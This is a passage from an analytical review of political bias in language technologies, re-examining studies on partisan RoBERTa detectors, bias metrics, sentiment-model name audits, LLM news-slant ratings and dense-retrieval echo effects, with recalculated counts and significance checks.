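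The researchers' list of positive words includes "support" and "endorse", but neither fits the blank between "I" and "with this statement". The score therefore depends mostly on whether the model prefers "agree" or "disagree". People write "I agree" and "I disagree" far more often on forums than in news reports, so Reddit text could change that preference for reasons unrelated to politics. A good check would be to reverse each statement and see whether the model's answer also reverses.

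Feng and colleagues also acknowledge that the test concentrates on Western debates, that its scoring is unclear, and that critics have called its statements vague and its results biased towards libertarian positions. Some statements, such as those about astrology and abstract art, have little obvious connection with politics. However, a second political questionnaire gave similar findings. The researchers also tested four models with reworded statements and seven different prompts, and found the models' positions moderately stable. They note on their code page, *PoliLean*, that results can vary with the prompt.

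Moderate stability is enough to support a move of 6 points, but an average move of 0.64 needs a margin of error, which Feng and colleagues do not give. The detection tasks provide separate evidence because they don't use the questionnaire.

### Overall scores on the two tasks

The researchers used two datasets for hate speech, with 159,872 and 276,872 examples. About 30 per cent of each was hateful. They used 29,556 items for misinformation, from a dataset based on the fact-checking site PolitiFact. The table gives balanced accuracy, which is the average of the percentages correct in the two classes. A program that labelled everything harmless would score 50. An asterisk marks a significant difference from the original RoBERTa.

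| Model | Hate speech, first dataset | Hate speech, second dataset | Misinformation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original RoBERTa | 88.74 ± 0.4 | 90.26 ± 0.2 | 88.80 ± 0.5 |
| Left news | 88.75 ± 0.2 | 90.19 ± 0.4 | 88.61 ± 0.4 |
| Right news | 88.45 ± 0.3 | 89.30 ± 0.7* | 86.51 ± 0.4* |
| Left Reddit | 88.78 ± 0.3 | 89.95 ± 0.7 | 87.84 ± 0.2* |
| Right Reddit | 88.34 ± 0.2* | 89.87 ± 0.7 | 86.01 ± 0.5* |

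The left copies scored slightly higher than the right ones throughout. The gaps were less than 1 point for hate speech and about 2 points for misinformation. The misinformation gaps were well outside the reported margins, but Feng and colleagues compared one copy per corpus, so the margins don't include any variation between repeated runs of the continued pretraining.

A large change in questionnaire score does not always affect task performance much. Training RoBERTa on left-wing Reddit text moved its social score by 6 points, but on the first hate speech dataset the resulting detector scored within 0.04 points of the original.

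### Hate speech by target group

Feng and colleagues then broke the results down by the group each comment was about. They concluded that left copies did better on hate speech against minorities, while right copies did better on hate speech against dominant groups such as men and white people. The table shows the percentage of comments that each detector labelled correctly.

| Group | Left news | Right news | Left Reddit | Right Reddit |
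|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black people | 89.93 | 88.81 | 89.84 | 88.03 |
| Muslims | 89.98 | 88.68 | 89.90 | 89.26 |
| LGBTQ+ people | 90.19 | 88.91 | 89.96 | 88.43 |
| Jews | 89.85 | 89.74 | 89.50 | 89.00 |
| Asian people | 91.55 | 90.62 | 90.66 | 89.72 |
| Latino people | 91.28 | 89.97 | 91.15 | 89.31 |
| Women | 86.81 | 86.44 | 87.42 | 86.03 |
| Christians | 87.82 | 89.62 | 87.65 | 87.65 |
| Men | 85.63 | 86.93 | 86.20 | 83.69 |
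| White people | 86.22 | 86.35 | 85.13 | 86.86 |

The copies trained on news fit this conclusion. The copy trained on right-leaning news did worse on seven groups and better on Christians, men and white people. If the three groups with better results were random, the chance of getting exactly these three would be 1 in 120. That is fairly strong evidence of a pattern, although it comes from one pair of copies.

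The Reddit copies fit the conclusion less well. The right copy did better than the left copy on white people and equally well on Christians, but 2.51 points worse on men. That gap is the largest in the table between a left copy and its right counterpart, and it goes against the conclusion.

Some gaps are also tiny in absolute terms. The paper gives no counts for each group, but the counts must fit its figures for accuracy, precision (the share of flagged comments that are hateful) and recall (the share of hateful comments that the detector flags). For white people, the smallest total that fits is 1,560 comments, of which the left news copy got 215 wrong and the right news copy 213. For Christians, the smallest total is 1,223, with 149 and 127 errors, and for men it is 1,232, with 177 and 161.

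Although the right news copy was less accurate on minorities, it had higher recall than the left news copy for eight of the ten groups, including Black people, Muslims, Jews and women. That is, it found a larger share of the hateful comments. Recall was level for LGBTQ+ people and lower only for Asian people. The right news copy's lower accuracy on minorities came mostly from labelling comments as hateful when they weren't.

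If 300 of 1,000 comments about Black people were hateful, then at the published rates the model copy trained on left-leaning news would find 254 of them and wrongly flag 54 harmless comments. The copy trained on right-leaning news would find 256 and wrongly flag 67.

Judging by the whole test, a website using the right news copy would likely miss slightly fewer hateful comments about Black people and remove more harmless ones. Most of Feng and colleagues' examples suggest a different harm, with the right copies overlooking racist, sexist or anti-gay comments that the left copies catch, but the researchers chose those examples to illustrate disagreements. Raising the score at which the program flags a comment might remove much of the difference on comments about Black people. The right news copy's advantage on comments about Christians and men is harder to explain by the flagging score, because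 that copy found more of the hateful comments with almost the same precision.

### Misinformation by news source

For misinformation, Feng and colleagues concluded that left copies were stricter with right-wing outlets and less sensitive to misinformation from left-wing ones, and that right copies showed the opposite pattern. They again give percentages without counts, but the smallest possible counts can be calculated because an outlet's percentages must all be whole numbers of items divided by the same total. For example, the smallest total that gives the *Washington Times* scores of 82.35, 91.18 and 85.29 per cent is 34 items, with 28, 31 and 29 correct.

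For each outlet, the table gives the smallest total number of items that fits the published figures, and how many of those items each copy labelled correctly. Twice that total would also fit, but only if every count behind those figures happened to be even.

| Outlet | Items | Left news | Right news | Left Reddit | Right Reddit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HuffPost | 142 | 127 | 127 | 126 | 129 |
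| *New York Times* | 158 | 136 | 137 | 132 | 137 |
| CNN | 185 | 162 | 165 | 157 | 168 |
| NPR | 77 | 69 | 70 | 71 | 65 |
| *Guardian* | 45 | 37 | 39 | 38 | 38 |
| **Left-wing outlets** | **607** | **531** | **538** | **524** | **537** |
| Fox News | 87 | 81 | 77 | 78 | 80 |
| *Washington Examiner* | 28 | 26 | 24 | 27 | 27 |
| Breitbart | 46 | 42 | 41 | 37 | 39 |
| *Washington Times* | 34 | 28 | 28 | 31 | 29 |
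| *National Review* | 27 | 26 | 25 | 26 | 26 |
| **Right-wing outlets** | **222** | **203** | **195** | **199** | **201** |

Many of the gaps equal one or two items. The gap of 3.7 percentage points between the news copies for *National Review* is one item, and a gap of 7.1 points for the *Washington Examiner* is two.

Combining the outlets on each side gives a fairer test. The copy trained on right-wing news correctly labelled seven more items from left-wing outlets than the copy trained on left-wing news, and eight fewer from right-wing outlets. This is the pattern Feng and colleagues describe, but it is weak. The significance of the eight-item difference depends on how many of the 222 items the two copies labelled differently. Their precision and recall imply at least 12. The p-value is 0.04 if the number was exactly 12, but 0.06 if it was 14, which misses the usual 0.05 threshold.

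The Reddit copies do not show the pattern, since the right copy did better on both sets of outlets. Both copies caught 209 of the 264 false items from left-wing outlets, but the right copy did better there because it wrongly flagged only 15 genuine items, compared with 28 for the left copy.

The ten outlets also supplied only 829 of the 5,911 test items. On those 829, the copy trained on left-leaning news got 734 correct and the copy trained on right-leaning news got 733. The 2-point gap in their overall misinformation scores must therefore come almost entirely from items from other sources, which the breakdown leaves out.

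One passage labelled fake disputes Trump's claim that crime was reaching record levels. Feng and colleagues count the copies trained on right-leaning news as wrong for calling the passage true. If other labels are as hard to understand, some of the measured errors may not be failures to spot false news.

The experiment provides good evidence that partisan text can change a detector's errors, and some evidence that partisan news changes them differently for different target groups. It does not establish that each side's model is less likely to flag its own side's misinformation.

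### Whether a bias score predicts errors

Most studies of embeddings only measure bias, and assume that a more biased embedding will make a program that uses it less fair. Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues (2020) tested that assumption on hundreds of models in *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias*. They studied bias about gender and migrants, not politics, using word2vec and fastText embeddings in English and Spanish.

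The researchers made embeddings more and less biased in two ways. One method removed up to 5 per cent of the training text, either sentences that fit a stereotype, such as one calling a woman a talented housekeeper, or sentences that went against one. The other moved chosen words closer together or further apart in a finished embedding. After each change, the researchers measured the WEAT score, trained a program on the altered embedding and measured the program's gap in precision or recall between groups. If WEAT predicted harm, embeddings with higher scores would consistently produce larger gaps.

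WEAT scores did not reliably track the performance gaps. The clearest relationship was in coreference resolution, the task of working out who a pronoun refers to. A biased program might link "she" to a nurse when the sentence means a farmer. With word2vec, the WEAT scores had a moderate positive correlation with the gaps, but with fastText there was no significant correlation. A relationship was most likely to appear in this task because the test sentences and the WEAT lists both use common career words.

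English hate speech detection showed no overall correlation. Changing the finished embedding gave a moderate positive correlation with the recall gap, while changing the training text gave a negative one. In Spanish, neither gender bias nor bias against migrants showed a reliable positive correlation.

Even the direction of the bias depended on the algorithm. Before any alteration, detectors built on fastText had precision 10 points higher for hate speech against men than for hate speech against women, while those built on word2vec had precision 4 points lower for hate speech against men.

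Part of the problem may have been a mismatch between the two measurements. *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings* (2024) repeated the analysis with words taken from the task tests. The correlations for coreference became moderate to high, but those for hate speech stayed close to zero. *Choose Your Lenses* (2022) found a similar effect in language models. An earlier study had measured internal bias and task bias on the same dataset, and the two correlated strongly. When the internal measurement used a different dataset, the correlation disappeared (r² = 0.025).

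A bias score can therefore predict errors when it uses the same words as the task, but even then it sometimes doesn't. This is consistent with the Chinese headline experiment, where association scores matched the labels poorly.

### How much comes from the task data

A program learns from its labelled examples as well as from its pretraining, and those examples can be biased too. In *Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need*, Steed, Panda and colleagues (2022) tried to separate these two sources of bias, also using RoBERTa. One task was to identify which of 28 occupations a person had from their online biography, using more than 400,000 biographies. The other was to detect toxic comments on Wikipedia's discussion pages.

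The researchers either added random noise to the pretrained model's word vectors or used a standard method to remove bias from them. In another test, they skipped pretraining. These changes had little effect on the gaps in the occupation task. However strongly they applied the bias removal, the model still recognised surgeons who used "he" about 1.3 times as often as surgeons who used "she". The pattern of gaps across occupations was almost the same with and without pretraining (a correlation of 0.93). In the toxicity task the correlation was lower, at 0.64, so pretraining mattered more there.

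To compare the two sources directly, they fitted an equation of the form

log(recall for "she" / recall for "he") = β₀ + β₁ × bias in the pretrained model + β₂ × share of "she" in the task data + controls

for each occupation. The task data had the larger effect. A 10 per cent increase in the share of biographies using "she" went with a 6.5 per cent rise in the recall ratio. Reducing the pretrained model's bias by as much as the removal method did for nurses went with a rise of only 0.5 per cent.

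Fixing the task data can still be hard. When Steed and colleagues balanced the number of "he" and "she" biographies in each occupation, the gaps hardly changed. The share of each pronoun is probably a proxy for subtler differences in how the biographies describe men and women, and balancing the numbers doesn't remove those differences.

Pretraining can also preserve a bias that the task data no longer contains. In the toxicity task, the researchers removed every comment that mentioned an identity term such as "gay". A model without pretraining lost its pattern of bias (a correlation of 0.09 with the original pattern), but the pretrained model kept most of it (0.93). It labelled the word "gay" as toxic even though the word appeared in none of the comments used for its final training. A model pretrained on slanted news could similarly keep an association with a politician whom the labelled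 examples never mention.

Other studies find that reducing bias before a model is trained on its final task can help. *On Transferability of Bias Mitigation Effects in Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2020) reports that models first trained on a task designed to reduce bias kept some of the benefit after training on a new task without any such correction. *When Do Pre-Training Biases Propagate to Downstream Tasks?* (Ladhak, Durmus and colleagues, 2023) found that changes made after pretraining did not alter which types of bias appeared in text summarisation.

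The results of Steed and Feng are compatible. Feng and colleagues trained every copy on the same labelled examples, so their experiment shows that pretraining text has some effect but can't compare it with the effect of the labels. The effect they found is mostly 1 or 2 points, as one would expect if the labels matter more. Their detectors also learned from a lot of labelled data, with 76,736 comments in the smaller hate speech dataset and 20,690 items for misinformation. The left and right copies differed most on misinformation, which had the fewest labelled examples, but the tasks also differ in other ways. A better test would train the same copies on 1,000, 5,000 and 20,000 examples of one task. If pretraining matters more when labels are scarce, the gap between the copies should shrink as the number of examples grows.

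### Evidence from newer models

RoBERTa is small and old by current standards, and newer studies mostly address parts of the question with different designs. Repeating the experiment exactly would require retraining the partisan models on the original text, because Feng and colleagues did not release them, citing ethical concerns. The news collection is public, and researchers can apply for access to the Reddit posts.

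In the closest newer experiment, Waight and colleagues continued pretraining Llama 2 on Chinese state media and compared this with training on other text, a control that Feng's detection tasks lack. They measured how favourable the model's answers were to the government, using another language model to rate them, so the experiment does not show how a detector's errors would change.

*Ideology-Based LLMs for Content Moderation* (2025) tests detection, but it changes the instructions instead of the training text. It assigned left-wing or right-wing personas to Llama and Qwen models and had them identify hate speech against political groups. With Llama 3.1 8B, the smallest model, left-wing personas flagged more content whichever side it attacked. With the larger Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen2.5 32B, each persona was more sensitive to attacks on its own side. Feng and colleagues reported a similar pattern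 for target groups. But a persona shows what a model can imitate on request, and a model trained on mixed text can imitate both sides.

In *The Amplifying Mirror*, Tam (2026) used text from Congress labelled by party to find a direction in one of Llama 3.1 8B's middle layers that separates Republican from Democratic text. Given one text from each party, the direction ranks them correctly 94.5 per cent of the time. When Tam strengthened or removed the component along this direction during writing, the model's output shifted systematically. This shows that the representation affects what the model does, which a correlation between a bias score and a task cannot establish. However, the experiment concerns the text a model writes, and the direction could have come from any of the political text in its training data, not only the news.

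## Audits of published word vectors and sentiment models

Most people who use word vectors or a sentiment program download a finished one and can't retrain it on different news to see what changes, but they can still audit it. In an audit, researchers change only the politically loaded part of the input, such as a politician's name, and compare the outputs. If a sentiment program scores "Smith went to the shop" at 52 and "Jones went to the shop" at 47, the names account for the difference. Researchers can audit a search system the same way, by changing the query. An audit measures what a model does, but it can't by itself identify which part of the training is responsible.

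### Google News vectors and six other sets

An audit of static word vectors compares their positions, because the vectors produce no output to test. In *Wide range screening of algorithmic bias in word embedding models*, Rozado (2020) did this for seven sets of pretrained English vectors. Rozado also found 28 earlier papers on bias in word embeddings, of which 26 discussed gender and none reported a political bias.

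| Training text | Algorithm | Billions of words |
|---|---|---|
| Google News | word2vec | 100 |
| Wikipedia and Gigaword (a newswire archive) | GloVe | 6 |
| Twitter | GloVe | 27 |
| Common Crawl (web pages), smaller version | GloVe | 42 |
| Common Crawl, larger version | GloVe | 840 |
| Common Crawl | fastText | 600 |
| Wikipedia, other web pages and news | fastText | 16 |

Rozado used much the same correlation score as the later study of individual outlets. The main list of positive and negative words had 3,623 entries, and Rozado repeated the test with 16 other lists. In all seven sets of word vectors, positive words tended to lie nearer the liberal end and negative words nearer the conservative end.

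*Algorithmic Bias and the Biases of the Bias Catchers* (Rozado, 2019), an earlier version of the study, averages the correlations for each axis over the seven sets and 17 lists, giving longer lists more weight.

| Conservative end | Liberal end | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Words for conservatives | Words for liberals | 0.29 |
| 20 influential conservatives | 20 influential liberals | 0.23 |
| Republican presidential candidates | Democratic presidential candidates | 0.20 |
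| "Far right", "extreme right" | "Far left", "extreme left" | 0.20 |
| "Conservatism" and similar words | "Liberalism" and similar words | 0.17 |
| Republican Party | Democratic Party | 0.13 |

These are mild to moderate associations. Suppose someone picks one positive and one negative word at random from a list with equal numbers of each. With a correlation of 0.29, the positive word will lie nearer the liberal end about 67 times in 100. With 0.13, it will do so about 58 times, and with no association, 50 times. For comparison, the correlation between African-American first names and negative words was 0.17, and the correlation between physical beauty and positive words was 0.64.

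Part of the largest figure may come from the everyday senses of "liberal". Rozado looked for pairs of opposites that lined up with the first axis and found "generous", "broad-minded" and "tolerant" at the liberal end, and "stingy", "narrow-minded" and "intolerant" at the conservative end. "Democratic" is also a term of praise in its non-party sense. The names of politicians and commentators don't have these double meanings but still gave correlations of 0.20 and 0.23, so double meanings can't explain the whole pattern.

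Rozado removed a random quarter of the words that defined each axis, repeated this 500 times, and got almost the same results. Removing three-quarters often weakened an association but rarely reversed it. Results were less dependable with very short sentiment lists. On the axis for presidential candidates, WEAT's 50-word list gave a correlation of 0.04, while the other 16 lists gave between 0.15 and 0.53.

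A single axis also can't separate economic from social conservatism. Gordon and colleagues suggested adding a second axis, from authoritarian to libertarian, but expected the same difficulty in finding words that define it.

The Google News vectors did not stand out from the rest. Across all the axes, results from different sets correlated at 0.77 on average. That average covers wealth, beauty, age and other subjects as well as politics, so agreement on politics alone may be lower. The Google News set is also the only one made with word2vec, so any difference could have come from the algorithm.

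The audit gives no evidence that news produces a stronger political association than other text. It also can't rule out news as a source of the association, because at least two of the other collections contain news articles and Common Crawl includes news sites. Twitter is the most distinct source, and its vectors leaned the same way, though they did worst on general tests of quality. Vectors trained on single outlets leaned in both directions, so the lean of a large mixture should depend on which outlets supplied most of the text. Google released the vectors without the articles, so outsiders can't check which outlets those were.

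Rozado also doubts that "bias" is the right word for every such association, since some reflect facts. In the Google News vectors, for example, the positions of professions on a political axis correlated mildly with the parties their members gave money to.

### A test with politicians' names

A sentiment program produces a score, so an audit can directly measure how a name affects it. In *High Risk of Political Bias in Black Box Emotion Inference Models*, Plisiecki, Lenartowicz and colleagues (2024) audited their own program for measuring emotion in Polish political text. They had built it by further training a Polish version of RoBERTa on labelled posts from Twitter, Facebook and YouTube. Twenty psychology students had labelled 10,000 posts, with five students rating each one. On posts held back for testing, the program's scores for how positive a text was correlated at 0.87 with the students'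 ratings.

The researchers chose 24 politicians who appeared in public trust polls in October and November 2023. The program scored each name alone, then in eight neutral sentences about things like buying groceries, taking the bus or choosing a film, and in eight political ones about actions such as opposing a tax bill or promising more money for schools. Scores ran from 0 to 100.

Politicians from all four opposition groups scored higher than those from the governing right-wing coalition, United Right. Each cell in the table gives the gap in points, first for the original program and then for a version trained without the posts that named these politicians.

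| Opposition group | Name alone | Neutral sentences | Political sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| New Left (left) | 3.03, 0.76 | 5.46, 3.38 | 2.51, 0.90 |
| Civic Coalition (centre) | 5.83, 1.55 | 3.71, 0.87 | 2.30, 0.75 |
| Third Way (centre-right) | 5.73, 3.70 | 9.09, 5.93 | 2.72, 0.77 |
| Confederation (right to far right) | 6.15, 2.69 | 8.37, 4.64 | 2.56, 0.41 |

With the original program, the differences between parties were unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.008 for names alone, 0.049 for neutral sentences and 0.018 for political ones). The differences were smallest in the political sentences, probably because words such as "opposed" and "promised" gave the program other evidence of emotion.

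A small gap can still mislead a researcher who compares parties. If 1,000 posts about United Right and 1,000 about the Civic Coalition were equally positive, a gap of 2.3 points would make the governing coalition look less popular. Collecting more posts would not remove the error, because it is always in the same direction.

The statistics cover 22 politicians, because the analysis weighted each one by the number of training posts that named them and two had none. The statistics also depend on an adjustment for gender. The only two women in the sample were both from United Right, so the adjusted party gaps in the table in effect compare only men. The program scored the women's names about ten points above those of their male colleagues, and without the adjustment the p-value for names alone rises from 0.008 to 0.051.

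The researchers used the trust polls to check whether the program had simply learned which politicians the public liked. Trust alone accounted for about 20 per cent of the variation in the scores for names, compared with 49 per cent for party. When they added trust to the analysis, the Civic Coalition's lead over United Right fell only from 5.83 to 5.40 points. Public opinion does not seem to explain the gaps, though 22 politicians are too few to rule it out.

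### What removing the names changed

To look for the source, the researchers found 459 training posts that named the politicians, less than 6 per cent of the training set. They deleted these posts and trained a second version of the program with the same settings. All twelve gaps shrank, by an average of 58 per cent for names alone, 44 per cent for neutral sentences and 72 per cent for political sentences. None of the three sets of differences remained significant at the 5 per cent level (p = 0.076, 0.101 and 0.202), but with so few politicians this doesn't mean the bias had gone.

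Most of the change was in the scores for United Right. The score for a man's name linked to that coalition rose from 45.4 to 49.5, while the score for one linked to the Civic Coalition stayed at about 51. Training on the deleted posts had mainly lowered the program's scores for the governing side.

Both versions started from the same pretrained model, so pretraining can't explain why the gaps shrank. Chance could explain some of the reduction, since the researchers trained each version only once. Still, the consistent fall is good evidence that much of the bias came from the labelled posts. Steed and colleagues similarly found that task data mattered more than the pretrained model for gender bias.

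The source of the remaining gap is less clear. The pretrained model may already have associated some politicians with negative words. The labelled posts may also still have contributed, because the training set kept posts that criticised the government without naming any of the 24 politicians, as well as posts about the late president Lech Kaczyński, the twin brother of United Right's leader Jarosław Kaczyński.

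The researchers did not test the pretrained model separately. They could have trained it on labelled posts about sport or cooking and then given it the politicians' names. Yang and Roberts came close to this in their Chinese experiment, where the training headlines had no category for domestic politics.

### The annotators as a rival explanation

Plisiecki, Lenartowicz and colleagues (2025), in the journal version of their paper, conclude that the bias most likely came from the annotators' political views. Suppose two posts differ only in which politician announces a new road, and the annotators rate the first 2 and the second 3. Only the name can explain the difference, so the program learns to score the first politician lower. The annotators need not intend this, and they were instructed to judge the emotion in the text, not their own reaction to it.

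Deleting the posts removes both the annotators' ratings and the posts' wording, so it does not test this explanation. If the posts about United Right were harsher, a program could learn to link its politicians with negative emotion even from impartial ratings.

The researchers argue that the tone of the posts was not responsible for the Civic Coalition's lead. The average rating of the posts that named each politician explained only 17.5 per cent of the variation in the program's scores for names, and adding this average to the analysis hardly changed the lead.

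However, those averages come from the annotators' own ratings, so they should also have been lower if the annotators had marked down posts about United Right. The check therefore counts against both explanations, unless the two effects cancelled out, for example because politicians' own cheerful posts offset harsh ratings. A better test would have one group of annotators rate the posts as written and another rate them with the names hidden. Any difference between the two groups' ratings would measure the effect of the name.

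The annotators' political views fit the results only partly. Five months after the labelling, 15 of the 20 annotators answered two questions. All 15 agreed that gay and lesbian people should be free to live as they wish, 13 of them definitely, but they were divided on whether the government should reduce income differences. One might expect people with these views to favour the New Left over the Confederation, the most conservative of the parties. Yet the program scored the Confederation higher, both for names alone and for names in neutral sentences.

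Plisiecki and colleagues suggest that the annotators disliked the government more than they disliked any ideology. They may be right, but posts that criticised the government would produce the same pattern. The study's evidence points to the labelled data, rather than the pretrained representation, as the main source of the bias, but it doesn't establish how much of the bias in that data came from the annotators.

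A later study, *Reducing social biases in text-based emotion prediction* (Plisiecki, 2026), repeated the name test on a program that receives only an emotional value for each word and the grammatical links between words, not the words themselves. Party no longer predicted the scores (p = 0.69 or higher in all three settings), though the scores for names alone still varied widely. The program's scores were less accurate than RoBERTa's, correlating with the annotators' ratings at 0.72, against 0.88. This design prevents the program from learning about particular names from either pretraining or labels, so the result doesn't separate the effects of the two.

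### Name swaps without task annotators

A model can also show political bias without being trained on labelled examples of the task. In *Analyzing Political Bias in LLMs via Target-Oriented Sentiment Classification*, Elbouanani, Dufraisse and Popescu (2025) put the names of 1,319 politicians into 450 sentences from European news. They prompted seven language models, in six languages, to classify each sentence as positive, negative or neutral about the politician, and collected nearly 25 million answers.

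They kept only sentences in which swapping the name would not create a false or ungrammatical statement. They also wrote a male and a female version of each. A consistent model should then give a sentence the same label whatever the name. To measure departures from this, the researchers calculated

inconsistency = (1/m) × Σ H_i, where H_i = −Σ p log p

Here m is the number of sentences, and p is the share of names for which sentence i received a particular label. H is 0 if a model labels a sentence positive for every name, and 1 (with logarithms to base 2) if it labels the sentence positive for half the names and negative for the other half. The measure doesn't show which politicians received more positive labels, so the researchers also averaged the labels by political alignment.

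Every model was inconsistent in every language. The models generally favoured politicians of the left, centre-left and centre over those of the right and far right. This pattern was stronger in English, French and Spanish than in Russian, Arabic and Chinese, and stronger in larger models than in smaller ones from the same family.

The researchers then replaced each politician with an invented person of the same gender, birth year and country. The political differences largely disappeared, so the models had been responding mainly to what they had learned about the real politicians. Some smaller differences remained. Women's names received slightly more positive labels than men's, and Russian and other non-Western names received less positive labels than Western ones.

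Accuracy also rose slightly in most cases when invented names replaced the politicians' real ones. If a politician's reputation had helped the models classify how a sentence portrayed that person, hiding the identity should have lowered accuracy.

This audit shows that bias can exist before anyone labels examples for the sentiment task, but it doesn't trace the bias to news, or even to pretraining alone. The models learned from many kinds of text, and developers commonly adjust such models afterwards based on how people rate their answers, and those raters could have political views too.

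### Language models that label news

In *Political Alignment in Large Language Models*, Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues (2026) had 26 language models rate the political slant of about 1,060 news articles from October to December 2025. The models saw each article's headline and opening paragraph and rated it from −3 (far left) to +3 (far right), which produced about 27,000 ratings. Because these are general language models trained on mixed data, the results show how newer systems treat political text but not how training on news affects an embedding. Unlike in a name swap, the articles also differ in subject and style as well as slant.

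The researchers compared the ratings with labels from Ground News, a site that averages the ratings of AllSides and two similar organisations. On average, the models placed articles 0.26 points further left than these labels did. The shift was to the left for 24 of the 26 models and was largest for Microsoft's small Phi-3.5 (1.06 points). GPT-5 nano rated articles 0.09 points further right.

Some of this shift comes from the choice of articles. The sample contained more articles labeled strongly right-wing than strongly left-wing, so the average label was about +0.09. A model that rated every article 0 would appear to lean left by 0.09 points, a third of the measured shift. The measured shift is also an average over all the articles, so it doesn't establish the researchers' claim that models often rate neutral articles as left-leaning.

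Sakhawat and colleagues also report that the models recognised far-left articles much more often than far-right ones, with 19.2 per cent correct against 2.1 per cent. But the far-left figure comes from 78 ratings of only three articles, each rated by 26 models, so one unusual article could have changed the comparison. The far-right figure comes from 28 articles. The models gave about 15 correct ratings in each case.

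The comparison between the ordinary "Left" and "Right" categories is more reliable because it uses more articles, about 55 and 130 respectively. The models were correct 42.4 per cent of the time for Left and 25.5 per cent for Right. But Ground News labels outlets, not articles, so a model that calls a right-wing outlet's plain football report centrist is marked wrong. The gap could mean that the models overlook right-wing slant, or that the right-wing outlets in the sample published more articles with no visible slant. Labels for individual articles would help to settle this.

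The models also answered three political questionnaires. On the Political Compass, 25 of the 26 scored in the left-libertarian quadrant. The models' economic scores on a questionnaire did not predict their errors in labelling economic news (a correlation of 0.065), so a developer could not use those scores to choose the most accurate model for that task.

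## Audits of embeddings used to search for news

A search system can treat left and right differently even when every article it returns is accurate and relevant, because it also leaves out some articles and ranks others lower. A political error by a sentiment program, by contrast, is a wrong label that someone can check.

### How a dense retriever ranks articles

A dense retriever typically ranks articles by their cosine similarity to the query and returns the top k. Suppose vectors had only two dimensions, one for the minimum wage as a subject and one for political leaning, from left (negative) to right (positive). A right-leaning article lies at (3, 1) and a left-leaning one at (3, −1). A neutral query at (3, 0) has a cosine similarity of 0.95 with both. A right-leaning query at (3, 1) has a similarity of 1 with the right-leaning article and 0.8 with the left-leaning one, so the right-leaning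 article ranks first. For a left-leaning query at (3, −1), the order reverses.

This retriever echoes the lean of the query but has no fixed preference for either side. It would prefer the right-leaning article if it placed the neutral query at (3, 0.5), for example, perhaps because its training text mostly discussed the minimum wage in the terms that right-leaning outlets use. The neutral query's cosine would then be 0.99 with the right-leaning article and 0.88 with the left-leaning one, so everyone who asked the neutral question would see the right-leaning article first. A retriever can echo the lean of a query even without slanted training text, as long as its vectors differ with political lean.

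In retrieval-augmented generation, software adds the top search results to a chatbot's prompt and the chatbot answers from them, so the reader may never see the ranked list that an ordinary search engine would show.

### Matched queries about the same story

In *Retrieval Sensitivity to Identity Signals in Queries*, Tang, Deas and colleagues (2026) tested for an echo in five current dense retrievers and BM25, a standard keyword method that scores articles by the words they share with the query. The collection contained about 17,000 articles from AllSides roundups, which group coverage of one story by outlets with different leanings. The researchers kept only roundups with equal numbers of left- and right-leaning articles.

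A language model, GPT-5 mini, identified the angles, such as economics or fairness, in the centrist article from each of 1,000 sampled roundups. For each angle, it wrote one query that a left-leaning reader might type and one that a right-leaning reader might type, which gave 3,723 pairs. In one pair about a proposed $10.10 minimum wage, the left-leaning query is about how the proposal would help low-income workers despite some job losses, and the right-leaning query is about how it would harm jobs and small businesses.

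The researchers also collected real questions from two Reddit forums, r/AskALiberal and r/AskConservatives. People of any political leaning can post there, so the researchers used two language models to classify each author's leaning from the body of the post. They kept the 1,327 questions that both models classified as written by liberals and the 1,225 that both classified as written by conservatives.

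The lean of a set of results is

lean(q) = (R − L) / k

where R and L are the numbers of right- and left-leaning articles among the top k. Seven right-leaning and three left-leaning articles in the top ten give (7 − 3) / 10 = +0.4. Centrist articles count towards k but not towards R or L, so five right-leaning, three left-leaning and two centrist articles give +0.2.

For each pair of queries, the researchers subtracted the lean of the left-leaning query's results from the lean of the right-leaning query's results. They left out the centrist article that the queries came from, and used only pairs in which both queries found another article from the same roundup. For the unpaired Reddit questions, they compared the two groups' averages, counting only articles that two language models both classified as relevant. The table gives the gaps for the top ten results, with 95 per cent confidence intervals.

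| Retriever | Paired queries | Reddit questions |
|---|---|---|
| BGE-large | 0.027 (0.016 to 0.038) | 0.109 (0.028 to 0.193) |
| Qwen3-Embedding-8B | 0.023 (0.014 to 0.033) | 0.069 (−0.002 to 0.139) |
| Llama-Nemotron-8B | 0.025 (0.011 to 0.038) | 0.186 (0.079 to 0.297) |
| Octen-Embedding-8B | 0.023 (0.014 to 0.032) | 0.103 (0.037 to 0.176) |
| OpenAI text-embedding-3-large | 0.045 (0.035 to 0.054) | 0.136 (0.064 to 0.205) |
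| BM25 | 0.043 (0.029 to 0.057) | 0.195 (0.062 to 0.323) |

All twelve gaps are positive and significant, although the Reddit result for Qwen3 is borderline (p = 0.047). The gaps also persist in the top 5, 20, 50 and 100 results.

The effect on any one search is small. Replacing one left-leaning article in a top ten with a right-leaning one changes the lean by 0.2. OpenAI's gap of 0.045 equals one such replacement in every four or five pairs of searches, and a gap of 0.023 equals one in about every nine pairs.

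The Reddit gaps look much larger mainly because the researchers divided by the number of relevant articles instead of by ten. Only 40 per cent of the Reddit result lists contained any relevant article, and half of those had two or fewer. In a list with two relevant articles, replacing a left-leaning one with a right-leaning one changes the lean by 1, so OpenAI's gap of 0.136 would equal about one such replacement in every seven searches. Across the full top ten, the Reddit gaps ranged from 0.009 to 0.056, similar to those for the paired queries.

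### An echo can coexist with a fixed preference

A positive gap means that results for right-leaning queries are further right than results for left-leaning ones, though both sets may lean left or both may lean right. Suppose a retriever's results have a lean of +0.3 for right-leaning queries and +0.1 for left-leaning ones. The gap, or echo, is 0.2, but both groups of queries return more right-leaning than left-leaning articles. The midpoint, +0.2, reflects whatever affects both groups alike. Another retriever could score +0.1 and −0.1, with the same echo and a midpoint of zero.

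Tang's test subtracts one score from the other, which removes the midpoint, so it can't detect a fixed preference in the retriever. The researchers attribute any shift shared by the two groups to the collection of articles, but such a preference would produce the same shift.

The lean score also ignores the order of results within the top ten. Five right-leaning articles followed by five left-leaning ones score zero, even if most readers stop after the third. *Measuring and Addressing Indexical Bias in Information Retrieval* (Ziems, Held and colleagues, 2024) introduces a measure that gives more weight to balance near the top. In an experiment, this measure helped predict how much a list would shift readers' opinions, provided they clicked on at least one result.

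### Shared vocabulary

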